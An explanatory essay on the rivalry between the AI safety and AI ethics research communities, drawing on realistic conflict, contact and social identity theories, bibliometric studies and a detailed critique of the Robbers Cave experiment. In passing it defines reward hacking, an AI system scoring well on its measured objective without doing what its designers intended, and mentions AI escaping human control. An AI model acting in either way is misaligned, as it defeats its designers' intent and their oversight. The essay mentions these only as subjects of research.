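# Realistic conflict theory, superordinate goals and intergroup contact applied to AI safety and AI ethics

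## The two research communities and the question of reconciliation

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities both study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm and how people might prevent it. Safety researchers work mainly on loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk from capable AI systems, while ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability, power and the harm that systems do in use. The communities' purposes overlap, but their members seldom work together, and some are openly hostile to the other community.

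Social psychologists have studied rivalry between groups for most of a century, mainly among schoolchildren, ethnic groups and laboratory volunteers. Realistic conflict theory, contact theory and social identity theory differ on why groups turn against each other and on what reconciles them. Few studies have tested these theories directly on the AI safety and AI ethics communities, so most of what they imply for the two communities is inferred from research on other groups.

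### Origins, questions, venues and funders

Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, though their roots are older. AI safety grew out of warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more capable than people could escape human control and end human life. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned this worry into an engineering programme with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set out five problems:

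- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured objective without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work people cannot fully check;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing damage;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

The field also owes much to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their resources, and to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive now.

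AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms. It gained momentum when AI systems used by companies and governments caused visible, documented harm. Its researchers draw on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the ethics and safety literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found that typical subjects in AI ethics include algorithmic bias, facial recognition and the lack of recourse for people who lose out in automated decisions, while those in AI safety include adversarial attacks, self-improving agents and catastrophic risk.

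The two communities often approach the same problem differently. For example, it is hard to see why a large model produces a given output. An ethics researcher may ask whether a rejected loan applicant receives an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may trace the model's internal computations to monitor and control it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, attribute the contrast to two diagnoses of failure. Safety researchers tend to blame an objective that the designers misspecified, while ethics researchers tend to blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities on a larger scale, and so ask whose objective it was.

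AI ethics has two main conferences, both started in 2018: FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* noted the same gap in 2021, when safety researchers met at workshops within the large machine learning conferences. They still circulate much of their work as preprints and blog posts. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now draws both communities. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey respondents there because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it attracts many technical safety researchers.

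The two communities draw partly on different funders. By the rough estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave the field $409 million in 2025 and is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and Mellon, pledged $500 million over five years for work closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the foundations' fields as the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. These fields extend beyond AI ethics, so the two sums do not show how the communities' funding compares.

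### The letters of 2023

The rivalry between the two communities predates the exchange over the pause letter that made it famous. In November 2022, four months before the letter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to AI safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) opens with this remark.

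The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found (Fortune, 2023). Its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described the laboratories as locked in "an out-of-control race" and asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, take over all jobs and eventually replace humanity. It also called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, new regulators and public money for technical safety research. Nine days later, the institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

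The trouble began with the first sentence, where the signatories wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks and cited twelve works in support. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, came first in the alphabetical list. The paper's title likens a large language model to a parrot that strings words together by statistical pattern, without understanding them.

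Three of the four authors objected publicly within days. Gebru wrote, in a post that the news site ForkLog reproduced, that a main point of the paper was the harm done by claiming that such models have human-competitive intelligence. Gebru added that the signatories "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities suit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring harm already under way is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

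Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This defence fails for the Stochastic Parrots paper, because the sentence that cites it contains the claim about intelligence that Gebru called harmful.

The authors' reply combines a factual complaint with one about priorities. The first is that the signatories overstated what the systems of 2023 could do, and the second is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present victims. Researchers can disagree about the facts for years and stay on good terms, but the complaint about priorities sets the communities up as competitors, which is the kind of grievance that theories of group conflict address.

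On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at its release, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement does not mention bias, labour or any other present harm from AI. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, the center called it crucial to address the damage that AI already does, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

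Häggström records a surge of complaints after the two letters, and quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Critics also pointed out that companies gain when their executives describe AI as powerful enough to end humanity. Safety researchers complained that ethicists dismissed catastrophic risk with words such as "fearmongering" instead of sound arguments. Häggström, who works mostly in AI safety, had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but concluded from the literature that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

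### Two labels, many positions

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue against seeing the exchange as a fight between two united sides. In the stereotypes they describe, ethicists care about social harm, trace it to society and regard recent progress in AI as hype, while safety researchers care about human extinction, see a technical problem and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues grant that some differences are real, above all over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. But they argue that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many positions, such as those of open-source developers, security professionals, people outside the rich countries and "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. They add that both camps distrust technology companies' commitment to ethics and support many of the same policies.

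The lists of signatories from 2023 support them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, fits neither stereotype. Dori-Hacohen had presented work at AIES on how present-day AI could worsen existential risks, and objected when the pause letter cited it, telling Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Yet Dori-Hacohen also signed the extinction statement, as did Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later a co-author of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

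The meaning of "safety" is also open to dispute. Bristow and colleagues note that reserving the word for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. That definition would place most of AI ethics inside AI safety and remove the boundary between them, but they find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

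The two labels are still useful when the subject is group conflict. People act on the groups they perceive, and even a crude boundary can determine whom they trust, cite or invite. Bristow and colleagues themselves observe that the perceived conflict affects how far people in the field trust one another and collaborate. The researchers who have tried to measure the divide have also sorted papers and authors by these labels or close equivalents, so their results cannot be reported without them. However, repeating the labels may make them more rigid. They are safest as names for a person's main research concern, without assumptions about that person's philosophy, politics or view of the other side.

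### What would count as reconciliation

In psychology, a person's ingroup is the group they identify with, and an outgroup is a group they see as other. Because these terms depend on how people identify, two people who study the same failure of the same model may place themselves in different communities, and a researcher like Dori-Hacohen may identify with both or neither.

Hostility means actively derogating the other group or trying to discredit it. Ignoring the other group is different, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the same distinction between "radical confrontation" and "disengagement". Criticizing an argument or a policy is not hostility either, though one paper can contain both. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes AI companies for writing their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Building on a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, it also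 claims that the AI safety community has "deep ties to eugenics". This second claim challenges the legitimacy of the whole community, so it counts as hostility under this definition whether or not it is fair.

Reconciliation can mean any of three outcomes:

- **Less hostility.** Members stop trying to discredit each other. They may still never read each other's papers.
- **Regular cooperation.** Members work together repeatedly, for instance on an audit standard or a bill. They need not like each other.
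- **Merger into one group.** Members come to think of themselves as belonging to a single field. IASEAI's name points this way, as does the joint abbreviation "AISE" that Bo and colleagues use for "AI Safety & Ethics".

People who call for "bridging" the divide do not always specify which of these they want. The third is the most contentious. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis could dilute lines of research that do better separately, and argue only for joint work on shared problems.

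The theories differ on what causes hostility between groups. Realistic conflict theorists such as Muzafer Sherif, who tested the idea on boys at summer camps, trace it to competition for things only one group can have. They prescribe a superordinate goal, which both groups find compelling and neither can reach without the other. Contact theorists, following Gordon Allport, trace hostility to prejudice that survives because the groups rarely meet on good terms. They prescribe face-to-face or working interaction under Allport's conditions of equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities. Social identity theorists hold that even without competition, people favour their own group, partly because membership supports their self-image. A remedy that builds on this view is a common ingroup identity, a wider category in which members of both groups see each other as "us".

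An invented case shows how far the three theories' advice diverges. Two teams at one university, one studying bias in hiring software and the other studying deception by AI agents, apply for the same grant. Only one can win, and they begin to disparage each other in front of colleagues. A realistic conflict theorist would ask the funder to change the grant so that it pays for a project that needs both teams' skills, and pays neither team unless both deliver. A contact theorist would ask the dean to seat the teams together as equals and give them a common task, even if the grant stayed the same. A social identity theorist would look at what the teams call themselves and might propose one institute with one name, so that either team's success reflects well on everyone.

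Suppose the funder finds more money and pays both teams in full. If competition for the grant caused the hostility, it should fade. If the cause was prejudice between strangers, the money will change little until the teams meet. And if each team takes pride in being better than the other, they may compete over citations or press coverage instead. The remedies also lead to different kinds of reconciliation. The joint project secures cooperation for as long as the grant lasts, while the institute requires both teams to give up part of their current identity.

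## How hostile and how separate the two communities are

The public quarrel of 2023 involved a small number of prominent researchers, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of others who publish in the two fields. Two large studies of the literature cover far more of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers treat the other field, and Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They found little engagement between the fields and very little open attack in print, though both sets of figures need careful reading.

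### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, priorities and arguments, whether to criticize or build on them. The integration score reflects how far the paper combines the concerns of both fields in one framework.

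Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes. In radical confrontation, authors challenge the other field directly and reject its framing. In critical bridging, they engage just as directly but connect the two fields' concerns, for example by using a safety method to ask whose values a system should follow. In compartmentalized coexistence, they present both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the tensions between them. In disengagement, they do none of these things.

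| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of AI ethics papers | Share of AI safety papers | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers it includes. Confrontation is the rarest mode overall, with 26 papers from AI ethics and six from AI safety. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethicists. Safety researchers are about twice as likely as ethics researchers to write papers in the two modes with high integration.

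Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the others mention it only in passing. Among ethics papers that mention AI safety, 5.5% confront it and 4.8% bridge to it. Among safety papers that mention AI ethics, 0.9% confront it and 5.4% bridge to it.

Radical confrontation is a broader category than hostility. Some of the confrontational ethics papers argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. This is a factual dispute, which a researcher can pursue without ill will. The 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, which ties the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics, is in the same category but comes much closer to hostility. The count can also miss hostility, because a paper on another subject with one sentence disparaging the rival field scores low on engagement and counts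 as disengaged.

Confrontation and bridging tend to occur over the same subjects. About 44% of the papers in each of these two modes discuss how to frame catastrophic risk, compared with 21% of the coexistence papers. Roughly a third in each mode deal with reward modelling, the attempt to teach a system what people want. No paper in either mode works on making models robust to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The two fields therefore engage with each other over values and priorities, and hardly ever over engineering.

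### How far to trust the 95%

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons persuasive. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are weaker evidence than they look because the raters had by then seen the model's reasons.

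The 272 papers were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus a random 100 that it had called disengaged. Even if all 100 were labeled correctly, a sample that small can't rule out that the model mislabeled up to about 3% of the disengaged group. That would be roughly 100 papers, three times the number of confrontational papers. An error of that size wouldn't change the finding that disengagement dominates, but it could change the exact split among the rare modes.

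Low engagement scores show only that papers do not discuss the other field. They do not show that authors decided to stay away from it, although the word "disengagement" suggests this. Under the model's instructions, an ethics paper about an alignment technique gets the lowest score unless it also discusses safety as a field, which many authors would have had no reason to do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the safety collection partly from the output of 35 organisations, including Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, and it contains general technical work such as "Consistency Models", a paper on faster image generation whose authors were hardly avoiding AI ethics on purpose.

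The 95% figure also has no baseline, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not score two friendly branches of computer science for comparison. If researchers in two such branches ignored each other in 90% of their papers, 95% would be unremarkable.

The same data suggest that the two communities are less separate in what they study than in whom they talk to. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted each paper's content into categories of risk and remedy, 17% of the categories in disengaged ethics papers, and 28% in disengaged safety papers, came from the other field's list. The texts of the two fields have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more uniform, may explain part of the recent convergence.

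### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a stricter test than citation, since people rarely write a paper with someone they refuse to deal with. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that concerned AI safety or AI ethics. They then measured homophily, which here means the share of links that stay inside one field. It was 83.1% when they linked authors who had written together and 71.2% when they linked papers that had an author in common.

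Both figures depend on how Roytburg and Miller decided who belongs where. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and counted the matches for each paper. A paper with only safety terms is "pure" safety, one with only ethics terms is "pure" ethics, and one with both is mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on that author's papers. By this rule, 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics.

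That makes the 83.1% hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But under their rule a pure safety author can never coauthor a paper with a pure ethics author, because the paper would have to contain both only safety terms and only ethics terms. The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller appear to have assigned to one side.

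Their other results support this reading. They report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher stay within safety and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, these rates imply 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics. Internal links are therefore 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which leaves no room for a mixed category. So the headline figure seems to assign half of the regular authors to one camp or the other, although they have all used the vocabulary of both fields.

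The study's design also inflates the author figure. Each author's label comes from their papers, so a joint paper pushes all its co-authors toward the same label. Some of the similarity between co-authors therefore comes from the labelling method. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this cannot correct for the inflation because shuffling removes the similarity that joint papers create.

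The figure for papers is more reliable because each paper has its own label. About 29% of the links in the paper network cross between the two fields, compared with the 50% expected if links formed at random between two groups of equal size. The fields are clearly separate, but it is common for one person to have worked on papers in both.

Errors in the labels could instead hide some of the separation. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although many ethics researchers study how to explain decisions to the people affected. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, although safety researchers write about it too. The safety list even includes terms as general as "testing" and "validation". In an appendix to the December 2025 version, Roytburg and Miller report that the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics in a trial on 225 papers. They added a language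 model to remove irrelevant papers, which cut the collection from 11,831 to 6,442, but they still used the keyword counts to assign each remaining paper to a side.

### Distance and bridges

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chloe, Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five steps of each other. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the two fields are somewhat farther apart than they would be by chance.

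The fuller results in the appendix complicate this picture. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety researchers can reach each other, but only 15.0% of ethics researchers can. At that distance, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to a randomly chosen ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant. Some of the distance between the communities therefore reflects how loosely ethics researchers are connected to one another.

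Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between safety and ethics research is fragile and depends on a few central individuals, because the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are therefore related to the divide. The rest comes from the usual structure of academic networks, in which a few prolific people have many of the connections.

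AI safety also relies on a few brokers when it is mapped alone. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a team of social science doctoral students mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 well-known safety papers. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of its best-placed brokers. The team chose the papers by hand and warns that a different selection could change the results. Still, the map suggests that relying on a few brokers is normal within a single field, and so is poor evidence that two fields are estranged.

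Both communities may well distrust the race between companies, but the 2023 pause letter is a bad example of their agreement. Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence that both object to unrestrained AI development. But as Bristow and colleagues point out, ethics researchers wrote some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter.

### What the members think of each other

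Neither study of the literature deals with feelings, and no survey seems to have asked members of each community how they see the other. Surveys of AI experts usually ask about the risks themselves. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Ethics researchers were not a separate group, so the results cannot show how they differ from safety researchers.

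The survey by Bo and colleagues comes closest to measuring the divide between the two communities. They questioned 93 people and interviewed 17 to find out why so few researchers in either field run studies with human participants. They grouped respondents by type of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) instead of by community. Even these groups overlapped, since 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

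A result from Bo and colleagues bears on the complaint that the communities have incompatible priorities. Respondents rated four risks and placed both human extinction and biased decisions among the more serious ones. The technical, sociotechnical and governance groups agreed closely on severity, and the governance researchers differed only in expecting harm sooner. If this held across both communities, much of the quarrel over priorities would come from mistaken ideas about what the other side believes.

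It may not hold, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at IASEAI's conference, and people who attend a joint conference have already shown some willingness to meet the other side. Researchers who regard the other field as a fraud or a distraction probably stayed away. Even in this sample, there was some friction. One sociotechnical researcher said that the fields' goals are aligned although their methods differ. A governance researcher felt that the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

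### Why the difference matters

People who ignore each other need a different remedy from people who attack each other. A safety researcher may never have read a paper from FAccT and may have no opinion of those who publish there. This researcher has no prejudice or grievance to overcome, but might be helped by a practical reason to read the work, such as a shared technical problem or a reviewer who asks for it. An ethics researcher, by contrast, may have read a great deal of safety research and believe that it takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. More reading will not settle that complaint, which is about resources and whose suffering counts.

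Confusing separation with hostility could do harm. A funder who sees the 95% figure and pays for encounters between the fields would be assuming that people who meet will build bridges. But among ethics papers that mention AI safety at all, confrontation is at least as common as bridging. If new encounters followed that pattern, they would produce at least as many confrontations as partnerships. They might not, because researchers who now choose to write about the other field may be those with the strongest views.

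The literature probably understates how hostile the two communities are in public. Reviewers and editors tend to remove insults, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine social media or the forums where safety researchers debate, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A few dozen people with large audiences can shape how the two communities treat each other without publishing a hostile paper.

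Private attitudes may be milder than the public tone. Bristow and colleagues see widespread goodwill between the groups and warn of pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep quiet because each believes they alone disagree with their community's apparent view. An ethics researcher who takes loss of control seriously might not say so for fear of disapproval from colleagues who privately agree. A survey could test this by asking members of each community what they think of the other community and what they believe their colleagues think of it.

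## The Robbers Cave experiment and its critics

Realistic conflict theory owes much of its reputation to a 1954 summer camp experiment. Muzafer Sherif and four colleagues brought 22 boys to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, formed them into two groups, set the groups against each other and then tried to reconcile them. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues explained in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961) that they expected a superordinate goal to make hostile groups cooperate, and a series of such goals to gradually reduce the hostility. The camp was their third attempt, and the two earlier ones had ended differently.

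### Twenty-two similar boys

The researchers chose boys who were as alike as possible, so that differences in background could not explain any later hostility. All were about 11 years old, came from settled middle-class Protestant families in Oklahoma City, did well at school and had never met. The two groups were also similar in height, weight, athletic ability, popularity and camp experience, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave*.

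The researchers posed as ordinary camp staff. An observer stayed with each group for at least twelve hours a day and took notes out of the boys' sight. The groups arrived a day apart and spent about a week in separate parts of the camp. During that week, the staff gave each group tasks that needed everyone's help, such as cooking a meal from bulk ingredients. Each group soon had leaders, a flag, favourite places and a name, the Rattlers or the Eagles. The Rattlers cursed freely and prided themselves on being tough.

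Toward the end of the week, the Rattlers heard other boys playing on the ball field and wanted to "run them off". When the staff told them that the other group wanted to challenge them, they insisted on making the challenge first. They had not yet met the Eagles, and the staff had not yet offered a prize. Sherif and colleagues attributed the boys' eagerness to their having grown up with team sports, although social identity theorists could take it as a sign that rivalry needs no contest over resources.

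### The tournament

Two Eagles had left because of homesickness by the time the contests began, leaving nine Eagles and 11 Rattlers. The staff announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other events. The winning group would keep a trophy and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife, while the losers would get nothing.

The boys traded insults from the first game, although for two days the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The staff arranged for the Rattlers to reach the field first the next morning and find what was left of the flag. Fistfights followed, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag. They raided the Eagles' cabin that night and painted "The Last of the Eagles" on a stolen pair of jeans. The Eagles raided back with sticks and bats, then filled socks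 with rocks in case the Rattlers returned. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers took their knives and medals, and the staff had to pull the groups apart. By then neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

The rivalry also affected the boys' sense of time. In the second tug-of-war both teams sat down and dug in their feet, and the contest lasted another 48 minutes. The next day the observers asked each boy how long this part had taken. The median answer was 30 minutes among the Eagles, who had almost won, and an hour among the Rattlers, who had almost lost. Every Eagle gave a shorter estimate than every Rattler.

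### Seven meetings without a joint task

Sherif and colleagues first tested whether simply bringing the groups together would reduce their hostility. Over about a day and a half they arranged seven meetings: two sessions of psychological tests, a showing of two short films, a chance to set off firecrackers, and three meals. Each time the adults left the boys to mix as they pleased.

The boys sat or stood with their own group and jeered at the other. At the first test session, most of the Rattlers dropped their pencils after one of them noticed the brand was "Eagle". Two of the three meals turned into food fights. At the last one, lunch on the Fourth of July, the boys threw rolls and mashed potatoes, and kept throwing food after collecting their cake and ice cream. Both observers concluded that contact alone would not work.

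### Tasks that needed both groups

That afternoon the camp's water supply failed. The staff had closed a valve at the storage tank, covered it with boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's faucet. They announced that they needed about 25 people to find the fault. The boys searched with their own groups and met, thirsty, at the tank. For about 45 minutes members of both groups took turns pulling out the sacking, until a staff member finished the job with a wrench. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had no canteens. At supper a few hours later, the two groups were throwing food at each other again.

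The next day the staff offered to rent the film *Treasure Island* but said the camp could not pay the full $15. The boys voted that each group should contribute $3.50, which came to 31 cents for each Rattler and 39 cents for each Eagle. They treated equal shares between the groups as fair, even though the smaller group's members paid more. At the showing, most boys still sat with their own group.

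Two days later, at a lake 60 miles away, the truck meant to fetch lunch would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to its bumper and pulled. On the first try, with a couple of exceptions, the Eagles held one end of the rope and the Rattlers the other. By the second try the groups were thoroughly mixed. The Eagles' leaders wanted to cook separately, but the food came in bulk, and an Eagle began cutting the meat while the groups were still arguing. In the afternoon the groups traded tent parts, which the staff had mixed up so that neither group could put up its tent alone. When the truck stalled again before supper, the boys hardly needed to discuss what to do.

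The following day all the boys rode to Arkansas in one truck, though one Rattler objected to sharing it. On the last evening the groups took turns entertaining each other at a campfire. They asked to go home on the same bus, and during a stop the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone. Even so, the boys had lined up for supper in separate groups the night before they left. The Eagles' leader, Mason, still preferred separate activities, but fewer and fewer of the others followed him.

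### What changed in the boys' choices and ratings

Sherif and colleagues checked these observations by asking the boys whom they liked and disliked and having them rate each group on six characteristics, first around the end of the tournament stage and again on the last day of camp.

| Measure | Rattlers, first | Rattlers, last day | Eagles, first | Eagles, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
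| Rejections that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Ratings of the other group in the most unfavourable category | 21.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% | 5.6% |
| Ratings of the other group in the two favourable categories | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68.0% |

Most friendships stayed within the group. If the boys had ignored the group boundary and chosen friends at random from the other 19, Rattlers would have picked Eagles 47% of the time, and Eagles would have picked Rattlers 58% of the time. The Rattlers came fairly close to their figure, while the Eagles got less than halfway to theirs.

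Dislike changed more than friendship did. On the last day, 47.1% of the Eagles' rejections went to Rattlers, below the 58% expected from random choice. The boys still preferred friends from their own group but no longer singled out the other group for dislike. In the terms used for AI safety and AI ethics, the camp ended with less hostility and cooperation on shared tasks, but the two groups had not merged into one.

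The percentages are based on few answers. Eleven boys rating six characteristics give 66 ratings, so the Rattlers' fall from 21.2% to 1.5% was a fall from 14 ratings to one. In their significance tests, the researchers counted each choice or rating as independent evidence, although each boy gave several and the boys in a group influenced one another. The theory is about relations between groups, and the study observed only one pair of groups. Another pair might have behaved quite differently, and no statistical test on these 20 boys can rule that out.

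### How far the adults steered the boys

The most detailed challenge comes from Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer who studied the project's archive and interviewed former staff and campers. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes adults who did much more than observe. Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out in 1976 that the camps contained three groups, because the staff were also a group and had power over the other two.

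Sherif and colleagues had disclosed some of the steering themselves. They wrote that they included events such as cabin inspections so that they could adjust the scores and keep both groups hopeful. They also laid out the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win, because they feared the group would fall apart if it lost. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, confirmed this to Perry more than fifty years later.

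Other details are missing from the published account or differ from it. In the 1961 book an Eagle "found matches" before the flag burning, but Perry writes that the staff supplied them. Harvey had picked athletic boys, expecting them to compete harder and disparage their opponents. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who left the project after the 1953 camp, thought the staff had steered the boys into conflict and then out of it, according to *Them and Us* (2018), a review of Perry's book on the camps in the Dublin Review of Books.

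Adults also helped bring about the peace. The food fights stopped the morning after the water task, when the cook told the boys that the mess was taking up time needed to make good meals. Sherif and colleagues described the cook as having no special authority over the boys. Perry found that two cooks had threatened to quit unless Sherif took a firm stand on cursing and throwing food. The food fights therefore ended at least partly because of an adult's request, so their end can't be attributed to the joint task alone.

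The measurements could also have been biased. The observers knew what the study was meant to find, and Sherif had told them in writing to keep the hypotheses in mind as they took notes. They also interviewed the boys in their own group about who their friends were. A Rattler who sensed that the adults now wanted everyone to get along may have named some Eagles to please them.

Perry's evidence also has weaknesses. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) acknowledges speaking only to the former campers who could be found and were willing to talk, many of whom had hazy memories. Perry also recreated some scenes in the book and added dialogue. But the evidence that the researchers manipulated the boys does not depend on those scenes, because the researchers' own report describes the rigged scores and the timed discovery of the flag. These show that the boys' hostility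 was a response to competition combined with encouragement from adults. It is impossible to tell from this camp how much hostility competition alone would have produced.

### The camps of 1949 and 1953

The earlier camps are the closest thing to a comparison. In Connecticut in 1949, the researchers let the boys make friends, then split the friends between two groups, the Red Devils and the Bulldogs. The groups became hostile, as planned. The staff had them join forces against an outside softball team, but this brought only temporary peace, according to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, which draws on the project's papers. The researchers failed to resolve the conflict.

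In 1953, in upstate New York, Sherif's team again let friendships form before dividing the boys, this time into Panthers and Pythons. The two groups competed without becoming enemies. When one team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called the boys "soft". Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that its owners would blame the other group. The boys suspected the adults instead, and Perry reports that one boy found a staff notebook full of observations about the groups. Sherif ended the camp early.

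Sherif's explanations for this failure changed over time. The 1961 book attributed it to the boys blaming the camp administration for the friction. In other accounts, Sherif first acknowledged that the boys had discovered the experiment and later wrote only of "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment". Bazar credits the psychologist Frances Cherry with drawing attention to this again in 1995. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif's summary of the research programme, based its conclusions on the 1949 and 1954 camps and left out the 1953 camp.

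That omission matters because the boys at the 1953 camp competed under much the same plan and did not turn on each other. Anyone who counts only the other two camps will conclude that competition over a prize reliably produces hostility. Hostility developed in two of the three camps, and the staff pushed for conflict in all three.

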